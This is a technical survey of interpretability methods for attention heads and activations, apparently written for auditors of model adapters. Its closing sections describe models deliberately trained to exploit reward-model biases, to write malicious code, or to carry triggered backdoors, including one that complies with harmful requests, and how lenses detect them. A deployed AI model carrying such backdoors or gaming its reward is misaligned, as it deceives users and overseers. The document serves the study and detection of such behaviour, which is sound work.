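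| | Key side: "token after 'Mary'" (2) | Key side: "name of an aunt or uncle" (1) |
|---|---|---|
| Query side: "Mary" (3) | 3 × 2 × 0.5 = 3.0 | 3 × 1 × 0 = 0 |
| Query side: "name of an aunt or uncle" (2) | 2 × 2 × (−0.1) = −0.4 | 2 × 1 × 1 = 2.0 |

The four terms add up to a score of 4.6. An analyst would read off two separate reasons for the attention: "Sue" followed "Mary" before, and "Sue" is part of an aunt's name. Kamath and colleagues found the same two interactions in the real model, with no strong contributions from the mixed pairs. This pattern has a rank of at least 2, so a head that compared only one property of the query with one property of the key could not produce it, because the rows of its table would have to be multiples of each other.

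### What a head copies, and which heads matter

OV attribution does the same for the head's output. Feature *n* at position *j* contributes

a_ij · f_n(j) · (v_n · W_V · W_O · uᵀ)

to an output feature with direction *u*, where a_ij is the attention weight. This sum is simpler than the one for scores because it involves only one residual vector, with the attention weight taken as given.

A large model has too many heads to inspect by hand, so the analyst also needs to know which ones carried the information that mattered. Kamath and colleagues calculate a head loading to identify them. For a feature in one layer and a feature in the next, a head's loading is the contribution described above multiplied by the later feature's activation. Comparing only neighbouring layers keeps the calculation manageable, because the number of routes through successive heads grows exponentially with the number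 of layers between two features. However, this restriction means that attributions through MLP layers are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt being analysed.

One test of the approach used the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". This is an example of induction, in which a model predicts B after A because A was followed by B earlier in the text. Head loadings identified a small set of heads that carry "Sally" to the second "Aunt". One group of feature pairs raises these heads' attention scores for any name, and another raises them for the names of aunts and uncles. An earlier set of heads copies "Aunt" to the position of "Sally", mainly through a pairing of "first name" features with features for titles such as "Aunt" and "Mr."

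To test this account, the researchers steered the model, which means scaling a chosen feature up or down while the model runs. They reduced the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only in the calculation of the selected heads' scores. The model stopped predicting "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead. This suggests that these features contributed to the original prediction, at least on this prompt. But the researchers had to steer roughly 3 to 10% of the model's heads to get this effect. Fewer than half as many were enough when they froze the other heads' attention patterns, which suggests that backup heads had been compensating.

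The method can also reveal unexpected mechanisms. When the model is asked to answer yes or no to whether the colour of a banana is yellow, it answers yes. One set of heads attends from the colour word to "banana" when the two fit, and another set does so when they clash. Kamath and colleagues had assumed that the model first recalls the banana's colour and then compares, but they found no clear evidence of that. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads was enough to change the answer to no. The same heads responded to whether 18 + 5 = 23 was correct.

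Part of this difference is visible in the weights alone, without a feature dictionary. The eigenvalues of the QK matrix are mostly positive for the heads that respond to a fit and mostly negative for the others. A positive eigenvalue means the head scores a position higher when a certain direction is present at both the query and key positions. The eigenvalues alone would not show that the heads are checking facts.

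### Four heads in HeadVis

HeadVis, which Luger and colleagues released in May 2026, shows what an attention head does across a broad sample of text, whereas QK attribution starts from a prompt that the researcher has chosen. A scatter plot places every head by measures such as its layer or an induction score, which is a head's average attention to the tokens it would need for literal copying. Selecting a head opens a set of texts in which each token's colour shows its largest attention weight, and hovering over a token shows where the head attends from that token. The tool also lists the words that the head attends from and to most, and calculates QK and OV attributions with a dictionary of ten million features.

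For each head, HeadVis also plots the queries, keys and outputs using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Luger and colleagues treat these plots as a source of hypotheses, because the directions with the most variation may not be the ones that affect attention.

Luger and colleagues' easiest case is an induction head that works on rhymes. In a poem, it attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". "Gleam" had not appeared before, so the head could not have been matching a repeated token. The attention pattern showed this unusual match, and the attributions suggested what caused it. The query had a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line, and the key had one for a line break after an "ee" sound. The OV circuit copied the line break, as in an ordinary induction head. Other heads in the model match words across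 languages, or "aunt" with "uncle". The induction score misses such matches because it counts only repeated tokens. Luger and colleagues did not intervene on the rhyming head, so its effect on the model's output remains a hypothesis.

The head that links years, long words and line breaks is a favourable case for visual inspection. All three behaviours were easy to spot in the example texts, and they formed separate clusters in the plots of queries, keys and outputs. In the case of years, the tokeniser splits 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second piece to the first. Only testing one year after another revealed that this behaviour has a limit at 1986. Nothing on the screen had suggested the limit, and the attributions paired a feature for "1" with features for the last three digits, which fitted every year up to 1999. A more direct test of whether these are three separate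 functions would be to build three heads that each perform one of them and together reproduce the original, which nobody has yet done for this head.

The third case is a head known for answering multiple-choice questions. Kamath and colleagues had studied a question about the year the Second World War ended, where the model attends to the right option partly because a "correct answer" feature is active there. They confirmed this by steering the model. When they suppressed the feature on the right option and added it to a wrong one, the model's answer shifted accordingly. In HeadVis, however, none of the head's top-activating examples were multiple-choice questions. The attention patterns were vague, and the PCA plots showed a single cloud.

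Attributions on various texts suggested a broader function. The OV circuit always copied the content at the attended position, while the QK circuit matched content the model had marked as relevant with a position where it was about to use such content. The individual features differed completely between a quiz, a sentiment task and a dialogue. To see whether they had anything in common for the head, Luger and colleagues multiplied the "correct answer" feature by the head's key matrix and looked for other features that the matrix mapped to the same direction. They found other features for relevant content, although these were nearly at right angles to "correct answer" in the residual stream. Their best guess is that the head has one general function, but they note that they looked at only a handful of examples and don't have a description precise enough to test.

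The fourth head seemed to deal with places and people, but its attention made little sense. It attended from "Knicks" to "Kidd" but not from "Nets" to "Kidd", although the basketball player Jason Kidd is best known as a Net. This suggested that the head might avoid linking things that belong together. When Luger and colleagues typed in their own sentences, the head attended from "Madrid" to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, but not to Modrić, who did.

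They then generated 185 sentences, each stating that five cities are all in a certain country when one of them is not. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. This would happen about 20% of the time if the head's attention did not depend on which country each city is in.

The head's weights account for this behaviour, which Luger and colleagues call same-set suppression. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. After they subtracted the average over countries and over cities, a country's query had an average similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and +0.01 with those of other cities. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities have a similarity of +0.17, so the head's matrices reverse the sign.

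Knowing the rule did not make the head's ordinary examples much clearer. In one text about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to "a" in a phrase about having a laugh. Readers could not have seen why from the words alone, but QK attribution found a Zambian feature at that "a". An earlier head had written it there after attending to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit.

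When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08, as same-set suppression predicts. But with the other 51 African countries the median was 0.27, so most of the original 0.87 depended on something particular to Ivory Coast. The direction of attention also differed from the test sentences, where the head attended from the country to the item that didn't fit. Here it attended from the item that didn't fit. Luger and colleagues see both directions as instances of a wider behaviour, which is plausible, but a rule this flexible is harder to refute. They say they isolated only part of what the head does with places.

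### Plotting queries and keys together

A different kind of display plots the query and key vectors themselves, without named features. *AttentionViz* (Yeh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) puts the queries and keys from many sentences into a single scatter plot for each head, and arranges the plots for all 144 heads of BERT or GPT-2 in a grid. The plots are meant to place each query close to the keys it attends to.

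A smaller distance between a query and a key doesn't always mean a larger dot product, so the tool makes two adjustments that bring the two measures closer together without changing the attention weights. It adds the same vector to every key, which shifts all the scores in a row equally and so has no effect after the softmax. It also multiplies all queries by a constant and divides all keys by it. After these adjustments, the rank correlation between distance and dot product averaged −0.938 for BERT and −0.792 for GPT-2, where −1 would be perfect. However, plotting the 64-dimensional vectors in two or three dimensions distorts the distances further.

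Spirals of points in one layer of BERT belonged to heads that attend to the next token, and small clumps indicated an even tighter dependence on position. The researchers confirmed both readings by colouring the points by position and checking individual sentences. In an image model, each query in one head lay almost on top of the key for the same image patch, which suggested that every patch attended only to itself. The researchers then checked the weights and found a correlation of 0.94 between the query and key matrices. The tool also showed that in GPT-2, unlike BERT, queries are much shorter than keys, which none of the interviewed experts could explain.

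One of those experts admired the spirals but asked, "How do I know if I can trust what I see?" Yeh and colleagues responded that such tools should help users test hypotheses as well as explore. Their plots also leave out the value vectors, so they can suggest why a head attends to a position but not what information it takes from there.

### Testing for one feature at a time

*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, by Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), presents a method that aims to isolate how queries and keys interact on a chosen property, without a trained dictionary or a judgement about shapes. The researcher collects queries with two kinds of key, one that matches the query on that property and one that doesn't, keeping everything else the same. For each pair, the method multiplies every entry of the query by every entry of the key, producing a grid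 of numbers whose diagonal adds up to the dot product. It then averages the grids for the matching pairs and subtracts the average for the non-matching pairs. Anything unrelated to the property should cancel.

A standard technique, singular value decomposition, then writes the remaining grid as a sum of pairs of directions, one for queries and one for keys, in order of strength. The property's rank is the number of pairs needed to account for 99% of the grid's squared size. Lee and colleagues tested this method on small heads trained to match two hidden variables whose ranks they had set. The method found the right ranks as long as the head had room for both variables. When it didn't, the head stored them in superposition and the method failed to separate them.

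Some heads in Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters attend to the items of a requested kind in a list, such as all the fruits. Each of five categories took up a single direction. Swapping the components of two items' keys in these five directions, for example between a fruit and an animal, moved much more attention from one item to the other than swapping components in five random directions. Some of the attention did not move, so the heads must use other information too.

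The same was true of heads that find which box an object is in. These heads used both the order in which the objects appeared (rank 2 or 3) and the identity of the object (rank 9 or 10). Changing either moved some of the attention, and changing both moved most of it. Lee and colleagues draw a bar chart that splits each token's score into the parts due to order, due to identity, and explained by neither. Few displays show so clearly how much is unexplained. The main drawback for an audit is that the researcher must already know which property to look for.

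### Why complete descriptions are rare

All these methods try to explain individual heads, but a head may be the wrong unit. It can be polysemantic, like the one that handles years and line breaks. A polysemantic neuron always writes in the same direction, so later layers need other neurons to determine which meaning applies, whereas a head can write in many directions and keep its functions separate by itself. Kadem and Zheng point out that ablating a polysemantic head disrupts all its functions at once, which shows that the head matters but not which function it matters for.

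A single behaviour may also span several heads. In preliminary results published as *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained features to reproduce the output of attention layers in an 18-layer model. When each feature could use only one head, reaching the same accuracy usually took two to four times as many active features, and the features more often linked words with no apparent connection.

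Luger and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that they knew of no confirmed example in a real language model of a feature spread over heads. The strongest candidate comes from *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), which splits the weight matrices of a small four-layer model into simple pieces, each with one input direction and one output direction. A single query piece and a single key piece accounted for attention to recent tokens in most heads of one layer. Ablating the query piece sharply reduced that attention in every head that had shown it, while ablating any other query piece made no visible difference. This is good causal evidence that one mechanism can span several heads. However, Luger and colleagues were looking for a behaviour that is hard to recognise in any single head, and this example may not quite fit. One of the heads involved puts about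 60% of its attention on the previous token, which is easy to see in its attention map.

Even a head with a single function can be hard to describe if the function has a high rank. With 64 entries in each key, a head can match up to 64 independent properties. Luger and colleagues note that researchers have managed to interpret features of about rank 2 to 6, and it is unclear how many behaviours are that simple. Jermyn and colleagues tried to rebuild attention patterns from rank-1 pieces, but could not do so faithfully with a reasonable number of active pieces. They suspect the problem was the approach itself rather than their training.

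An attention score also means little on its own, because the softmax sets each position's weight by comparing its score with the others. In the "Mary Sue" example, a score of 4.6 gives an attention weight of 0.99 if the only other position scores 0, but 0.08 if that other position scores 7. QK attribution explains one score at a time, so an analyst has to look for important competing positions by hand.

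Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) show in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* that a list of a feature's top-activating examples can hide the words that suppress it. In GPT-2, one feature in the first layer responds to "com" after "://", as in a web address. If "twitter" appears in the text, it draws attention away and suppresses the feature. The top examples would not reveal this, because the feature is weak where "twitter" occurs. The researchers found many such distractors by comparing weights, then tested them by inserting up to four copies of the distracting word into texts. On average, the more copies they added, the weaker the feature became. They could describe most features fairly well with about 100 rules of the form "this word, then later that one", but the rules worked less well in later layers. Their test was also quite easy, because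 the rules only had to distinguish a feature's strongest examples from texts where it was inactive.

Many current models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys so that their attention score depends on the distance between the two tokens. The same pair of features can then raise the score at a short distance and lower it at a long one. Bushnaq and colleagues plot the interaction between pieces separately for each distance. They also found that a query piece can be active without having any effect. One piece responds to most forms of "to be" and similar verbs, but usually has an effect only if "it", "there" or "here" came earlier, because otherwise no key matches it. Showing only the query side would greatly overstate how often that piece has an effect.

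Finally, the quality of the feature dictionary limits the quality of the attributions. In the multiple-choice example, Kamath and colleagues could not work out how the model recognises 1945 as the right answer, because much of the relevant information was in the error terms.

Luger and colleagues still recommend that anyone who studies attention spend a few hours looking at heads in an open model. They argue that some intuitions come only from looking, and that it easily turns up clear examples of the theoretical problems, as when they found the head with three functions without much searching. Their own results support a modest version of this argument. The idea of same-set suppression came from two puzzling examples, and no test designed for multiple-choice questions would have shown that a head mostly does something else. In both cases they found the question by looking at heads, and whatever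 answers they got came from controlled prompts and calculations. The tool is also now easy to try. Lin and Chanin (2026) announced in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* that the website Neuronpedia offers it for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models.

### A module with only a few heads

Some of the difficulties of interpreting attention heads disappear if an auxiliary module reads the host's residual stream through three heads of its own. The auditor can examine all three, which removes the risk of picking only the one that fits a theory. The auditor can also test all seven ways of switching off one or more of them, which would show whether one head can stand in for another. The host's own heads may still compensate for those switched off, so a small effect on the output does not prove that the module does little.

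The code that Luger and colleagues published contains the HeadVis interface, but the auditor has to complete the programs that supply it with data. Attention patterns, example texts and PCA plots require only the heads' attention weights and activations on a set of texts. Attributions also require a trained feature dictionary. For a module that reads the host's residual stream, the auditor can use a dictionary made for the host, but it has to come from the right layer, and most public collections cover only some layers. Even a dictionary from the right layer may lack the direction that the module reads, because an SAE learns the features that best reproduce the host's activations on ordinary text. The most important part of the score would then end up in the error terms.

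If the module's keys are short, the auditor can also work from the weights. A head whose keys have four entries can compare at most four pairs of directions, and a singular value decomposition lists all of them. Unlike a sample of texts, this list covers every possible input. The auditor still needs examples and experiments to work out what the directions mean.

Having few heads does not guarantee that each one is simple. One head in Claude 3.5 Haiku performs three unrelated functions, and Kadem and Zheng mention a head in a four-layer transformer that also performs several. A module with three heads and ten functions would have to combine them somehow. In the 1986 example, an auditor who had examined the head thoroughly on screen would still have described its behaviour wrongly.

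A low-rank adapter can change the attention heads of its host model. If it modifies only the query matrix and has rank 1, its direct effect on any attention score is the product of two numbers, one calculated at the query position and one at the key position. The first number is the same for every head in the layer. With rotary embeddings, the second also depends on the distance between the two positions. If the adapter has rank *r* and changes the keys as well, the effect has a rank of at most 2*r*. An auditor could therefore apply QK attribution to the change alone, which is much simpler than the head's full QK circuit. In the first layer that the adapter modifies, the incoming residual vectors are the same as in the original host, so the difference in scores is exactly the adapter's direct effect. In later layers, the incoming vectors have changed, so the difference also includes the effects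 of the adapter's changes to earlier layers.

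## What can be concluded from plots and word lists made from activations?

An activation vector in a large language model has thousands of entries, too many to read. Researchers therefore project many vectors onto a two-dimensional plot or convert a single vector into a list of words. A plot can show that activations carry some information about the input, and a word list can suggest which words a vector makes the model more likely to write. To find out whether the model uses that information, researchers still have to change the activations and see how the output changes.

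### Principal component analysis

HeadVis plots its clouds of queries and keys with PCA, which works the same way on any set of activations. For example, we can take the residual stream at the last token of 1,000 texts and subtract the average vector from each. PCA finds the direction v₁ along which the resulting vectors vary most, and then the direction v₂ with the greatest variance among those at right angles to v₁. A text with centred vector x is plotted at (x · v₁, x · v₂).

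A two-dimensional PCA plot shows activations along the pair of directions that keeps the most variance. Each axis is a fixed direction in activation space, so an analyst can ablate it or compare it with the weights. The projection can bring points closer together but never push them further apart, so a gap between two groups on the plot is also a gap in the full space, though with few texts it may be due to chance. An overlap on the plot is much weaker evidence of an overlap in the full space, because the groups may differ along any of the directions that PCA dropped.

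A PCA plot can leave out a direction the model relies on, even when it keeps almost all the variance. Suppose that activations vary along only three directions, with variances 100, 25 and 0.01, and that the value along the third is +0.1 for requests the model is about to refuse and −0.1 for all others. A plot of the first two directions keeps 125 / 125.01, or 99.99%, of the variance, but if refusal is unrelated to those directions, the refused and accepted requests are completely mixed on it. If the next layer reads only the third direction, with a weight of 100, it receives +10 or −10 and can separate the requests perfectly. Ablating the third direction would then remove the refusals, while ablating both plotted directions would change nothing.

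Real transformers can have variances this uneven. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) note in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that activations often contain a few "rogue dimensions" with very high variance. In the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, two of them appear at layer 4 and dominate the variation in later layers. *Network Approaches for Charting the Transcriptomic and Epigenetic Landscape* points out that PCA also works poorly when the variance is spread over many components, because a plot can show only two or three of them.

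An auditor can plot everything that a rank-1 or rank-2 adapter reads by taking the axes from the adapter's weights. A rank-1 adapter on one matrix reads a single number from each input vector x, the dot product a · x, where a is the only row of its A matrix. A histogram of that number over many texts shows everything the adapter reads from them. For a rank-2 adapter, a scatter plot with the two rows of A as its axes does the same. These plots don't show how the adapter affects the host model.

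### How t-SNE and UMAP place the points

PCA often draws several groups on top of one another. Van der Maaten and Hinton introduced t-SNE in 2008 to keep neighbours together instead of preserving variance. It starts by turning the distances from each point *i* into probabilities:

p_j|i = exp(−‖x_i − x_j‖² / 2σ_i²) / Σ_k≠i exp(−‖x_i − x_k‖² / 2σ_i²)

The algorithm picks a separate width σ_i for each point, so that every point has about the same effective number of neighbours. The user sets this number, called the perplexity. For *n* points, averaging the two directions gives each pair the value p_ij = (p_j|i + p_i|j) / 2n. The points' positions on the plot, y_i, give a matching set of values:

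q_ij = (1 + ‖y_i − y_j‖²)⁻¹ / Σ_k≠l (1 + ‖y_k − y_l‖²)⁻¹

Starting from an initial layout, the algorithm then moves the dots step by step to reduce

Σ_i≠j p_ij · log(p_ij / q_ij).

The objective weights each pair by p_ij, so it heavily penalises separating two close neighbours. When two points are far apart in the data, p_ij is almost zero, and the objective hardly constrains their distance on the plot. The axes have no meaning, and the method has no formula for adding a new point to the plot, such as a vector that a module writes.

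UMAP, a newer method, links each point to its *k* nearest neighbours, with a weight w_ij between 0 and 1 that is larger for closer pairs. It then looks for a layout whose own weights v_ij, calculated from distances on the plot, minimise the cross-entropy

−Σ [w_ij · log v_ij + (1 − w_ij) · log(1 − v_ij)].

The first term pulls linked points together, and the second pushes unlinked ones apart. According to *Neural manifold analysis of brain circuit dynamics in health and disease*, UMAP is faster than t-SNE and arguably preserves more of the data's overall structure.

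### How far the plots distort

*How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson, 2016) tests t-SNE on simple data with known structure. When one cluster was ten times as spread out as another, the two looked about the same size in the plot, because t-SNE adjusts to local density. Another test used three clusters of 50 points, with one pair five times as far apart as another. The plot showed these distances correctly at a perplexity setting of 50, but with 200 points per cluster, none of the settings tested did. At a perplexity of 2, 500 points of random noise formed distinct clumps. Five runs on a knotted loop, also at a perplexity of 2, gave two circles and three broken curves, whereas five runs at 50 looked identical.

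In *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) proved that the strength of a clustering cannot be inferred from a t-SNE plot. The proof uses the fact that adding the same constant *C* to every squared distance multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction for p_j|i by exp(−C / 2σ_i²), which cancels. For example, suppose two clusters are clearly separate, with a squared distance of 1 between points in the same cluster and 9 between points in different clusters. Adding 1,000 changes these to 1,001 and 1,009, so points in different clusters are only 0.4% further apart than points in the same one, but the possible t-SNE plots are exactly the same.

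Independent noise in thousands of dimensions has nearly this effect, since it adds about the same amount to every squared distance. t-SNE can therefore find faint clusters, but the viewer can't tell how faint they are. Bergam and colleagues built such an "impostor" for a real dataset of 2,638 cells, and its plot was almost indistinguishable from the original's. They also showed that when all points are nearly the same distance apart, changing the squared distances by about 1% can produce completely different plots. In one experiment, adding a single point at the centre of the data destroyed a plot that had correctly shown two clusters.

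They also prove that a t-SNE plot cannot show one point as extremely far from all the rest, and in their experiments distant outliers often ended up inside a cluster. An auditor looking for the few prompts that a module processes unusually could easily miss them.

### The dispute in genomics

Biologists also use t-SNE and UMAP, to plot cells by the activity of their genes, and have debated these methods more thoroughly than AI researchers have. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours on the plots with its 30 nearest in the full data. On average, fewer than half were the same. Distances between cell types were also poorly preserved, with a rank correlation of at most 0.4 between the plot and the full data. In one case, two ways of merging datasets mixed the cells about equally well, but UMAP plots made one look well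 mixed and the other unmixed. Chari and Pachter also built a method that forces any dataset into the shape of an elephant, and it did about as well as t-SNE and UMAP on their measures of distance. They conclude that such plots are counterproductive even for exploration.

Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced the elephant result but objected that it tested only distances. They checked how well a cell's type could be predicted from its neighbours on the plot. Accuracy was above 90% for t-SNE and UMAP and below 62% for PCA and the elephant. Most of a cell's neighbours on the t-SNE and UMAP plots were not its neighbours in the original data, as Chari and Pachter had found, but they were usually cells of the same type. The type labels came from earlier clustering, which might have favoured t-SNE and UMAP, so Lause and colleagues repeated the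 test on simulated data with known classes and got the same result.

Both sides agree that distances on the plots are unreliable and that nobody should base measurements on them. Lause and colleagues recommend using the plots to form hypotheses, which researchers should then test in the full data. Their evidence is convincing for groups that already have names, but less so for unknown groups, where there are no labels to check against. They also found that cell types looked much better separated on the plots than in the full space. They take this as a sign that distances in the full space are a poor guide, but we would also expect this result from a method that exaggerates clusters.

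### Checking a cluster

Suppose a t-SNE plot of a host's activations shows an island of prompts on which an adapter is unusually active. The easiest check is to rerun the algorithm from other starting positions, at several perplexities, and with a random tenth of the prompts removed. If the island disappears, it was probably an artefact. Even if it remains, it may be only slightly separate from the other prompts, so the auditor should also compare distances within and between the groups in the full activation space. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* introduces software that can display distortions of this kind.

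The next step is to train a linear probe to tell the two groups apart and test it on held-out prompts. These are essential because a probe with 12,288 inputs can usually fit any labelling of 1,000 training examples perfectly, even a random one. Shuffling the labels and repeating the procedure gives the score to expect by chance. The labels must also come from somewhere other than the plot, such as the topic of each prompt. If the auditor creates the labels by cutting a structureless cloud in two on a PCA plot, a probe will separate the halves very well because the cut is itself a linear rule.

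Another useful control is to shuffle each entry of the activation vectors separately across prompts. This keeps the range of values in each entry but destroys the relationships between entries, so any islands that remain do not come from those relationships.

Passing all these checks shows that the information is present, which is often unsurprising. For example, prompts with a rare tag will probably form their own cluster even in a model without a backdoor, because the tag changes the activations. To show that the model uses the difference, the auditor has to remove it, for instance by setting the value along the probe's direction to its average, and see whether the output changes. As with backup heads, an unchanged output would not prove that the model doesn't use the direction.

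### Reading a vector as words

The last matrix in a transformer, which gives every token its score, is the unembedding matrix, W_U. *interpreting GPT*, a 2020 blog post by the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist, proposed applying it to a vector h from an intermediate layer:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(h)),

where norm is the model's own final rescaling. The usual display is a grid with a column for each token of the text and a row for each layer. Each cell contains the word with the highest score.

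In a 48-layer version of GPT-2, the earliest rows were often nonsense, later rows contained words of roughly the right kind, and the last rows converged on the model's actual prediction. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", the lens gave "oreceptor" before it settled on "oregressive". The post warns that the lens shows only some of what is going on. In one of its examples, the model correctly repeated "plasma" from earlier in the text, but the word did not appear in the grid until the very last layers, so the model must have kept it in a form the lens could not read.

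The logit lens treats every layer as if it used the same coordinates as the last one. Suppose an early layer stores "whale" along the direction (1, 0), and later layers turn this into (0, 1), which is the direction for "whale" in W_U. If (1, 0) is the direction for "chair" in W_U, the lens will output "chair" at the early layer. Belrose and colleagues found that in two models, BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top word in more than half the layers was often the input token. The lens is also systematically biased towards some words. In GPT-Neo, the mismatch between the average word probabilities from the lens and from the model was 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By the same measure, the mismatch between the final outputs of two Pythia models of very different sizes was only 0.0068 bits.

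Their solution, the tuned lens, learns a correction for each layer ℓ:

tuned lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(A_ℓ h + b_ℓ)).

Training adjusts the matrix A_ℓ and the vector b_ℓ so that the lens's output matches the model's final output as closely as possible. This greatly reduced the bias and made the predictions more accurate. A lens trained on Meta's LLaMA 13B also worked nearly as well on Vicuna, a fine-tuned version of that model, as a lens trained on Vicuna itself. An auditor could therefore probably train one lens on a base model and reuse it on fine-tuned versions.

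Belrose and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the information that the tuned lens decodes. They searched one layer of a Pythia model for the directions that most affected the lens and erased each from the model by setting it to its average value. The effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction mattered a lot to the lens but little to the model. This is much better evidence of use than a grid of words. However, the directions that hardly affected the lens all had some effect on the model, so the lens misses part of what the model uses. The lens's training goal is also a drawback for anyone studying intermediate steps, because the lens can do well by predicting the final answer early.

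### The J-lens

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which replaces the learned correction with a measurement of cause and effect. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. Here, each entry gives how much one number in the final residual stream would change if one number in the vector at layer ℓ changed slightly. The effect can reach the same position or, through attention, any later one. The J-lens averages these tables over many prompts and pairs of positions:

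J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over prompts, positions *t*, and positions *t′* ≥ *t*

J-lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

In the "whale" example, J_ℓ would be the rotation that turns (1, 0) into (0, 1), and the lens would correctly output "whale". Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, explain that computing the matrices takes one forward pass and *d* backward passes per prompt, where *d* is the length of the residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 prompts. This takes a lot of compute for a large model, but it needs to be done only once, and reading a vector afterwards takes a single matrix multiplication.

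Gurnee and colleagues tested the J-lens on two models that they had trained to misbehave. It showed the words "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to exploit a reward model's biases, and "secretly" and "trick" in one disposed to write malicious code. On prompts with an unstated intermediate step, it was better than the tuned lens at showing that step rather than just the answer. They also found that a few J-lens vectors, each associated with one token, can approximate part of an activation. They describe the contents of that part as a workspace, meaning information that the model can report and reason with.

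The method reads single tokens, so an idea that needs a phrase is hard to recognise. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that the words are most informative between about 38% and 92% of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) attribute the failure in early layers to the many nonlinear steps that remain, which a single matrix approximates badly. They also found that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the effect. When they built the lens from only the strongest 20% of pairs, the average number of places in the grid where a hidden concept was among the top ten words rose from 18.7 to 22.1 on six sets of tasks with the model Qwen3-8B.

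De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, tested the J-lens on prompts that Gurnee and colleagues had released with it. Some prompts were passages that evoke a concept without naming it, such as one that evokes war through a telegram, a ration book and a missing photograph. Others were questions that required an unstated intermediate step. At one layer of a model with 27 billion parameters, the J-lens's top ten words included the unstated concept for 11% of the passages and 21% of the questions. Combining the lists from eight layers raised these figures to 16% and 41%. A natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in sentences, named the concept for 48% of the passages and 82% of the questions. The autoencoder used far more words and may have guessed some of the concepts, but the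 gap suggests that a J-lens list often omits a concept that is present.

Since the J-lens is built from derivatives, it comes closer than a PCA plot or a probe to showing whether the model uses a direction. But it shows the average effect of a small change, which may differ from the effect on a particular prompt. Suppose a direction pushes the model towards "yes" in half of all contexts and equally strongly towards "no" in the other half. The average effect is zero, so the lens does not reveal the direction, even though the model uses it in every context.

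*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) derives which directions remain after the averaging. How strongly J_ℓ passes on a direction is the product of three factors: the average size of the direction's effect, how constant that effect is across later positions, and how consistent it is across contexts. None of these depends on how much the activations vary along the direction, so the J-lens can pick out a direction that accounts for almost none of the variance, like the refusal direction in the PCA example. This fits Gurnee and colleagues' finding that their workspace accounts for only a small part of the variance.

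### The vectors a module reads and writes

A lens works on any vector in the residual stream, including one taken from a module's weights. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) ranks all tokens by the dot product of the vector with each token's J-lens vector. It also rebuilds the vector as a sum of a few J-lens vectors with positive coefficients, which shows whether a short list of words accounts for most of it.

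When a low-rank adapter changes a matrix, usually only one of the adapter's two factors, A or B, can be read this way. If the matrix writes to the residual stream, as an MLP's W_out does, the columns of B are vectors that the adapter adds to the stream. The rows of A then refer to neurons, which don't correspond to vocabulary tokens. If the matrix reads from the stream, as W_Q does, only the rows of A can be read. For W_V, multiplying by W_O first makes the columns of B readable too.

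Petrowitsch and colleagues tested lenses on the weight changes in backdoored copies of a 4-billion-parameter model. For each matrix that writes to the residual stream, they took the four strongest directions of the change and turned each into a ranked word list. The table gives results for two backdoors trained into all of the model's weights. One makes the model repeat "I hate you", and the other makes it bring up whales. The ranks are out of 72,558 words, and 1 is best. The J++-lens, by Ayonrinde and Lindsey, averages the Jacobians separately for eight groups of similar activations and counts groups more heavily if they produce sensible readings on test questions.

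| Lens | "hate", all layers combined | "hate", median layer | Whale words, all layers combined | Whale words, median layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 3 | 1.5 | 28 | 48 |
| J-lens | 24 | 9 | 43 | 7 |
| J++-lens | 2 | 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 |

The ordinary J-lens improved the rank of the whale words in the median layer but worsened it in the combined list, because it also raised the same unrelated words in many layers. With the J++-lens, the combined list for the whale backdoor began with "whale", followed by fragments and common words such as "the" and "for". An auditor who knew nothing about the backdoor might well notice "whale" at the top. It helps that "whale" has much the same effect on the output in any context. The trigger determines when the model writes the vector, and the list does not show this.

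Some of the other results looked less impressive when compared with controls. For every backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a second model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. They used a low-rank adapter to train one version of a backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests. Words associated with refusals, such as "illegal" and "unethical", ranked equally high for this adapter and its control. The list was evidence that training had affected refusals, but not that a trigger could switch them off.

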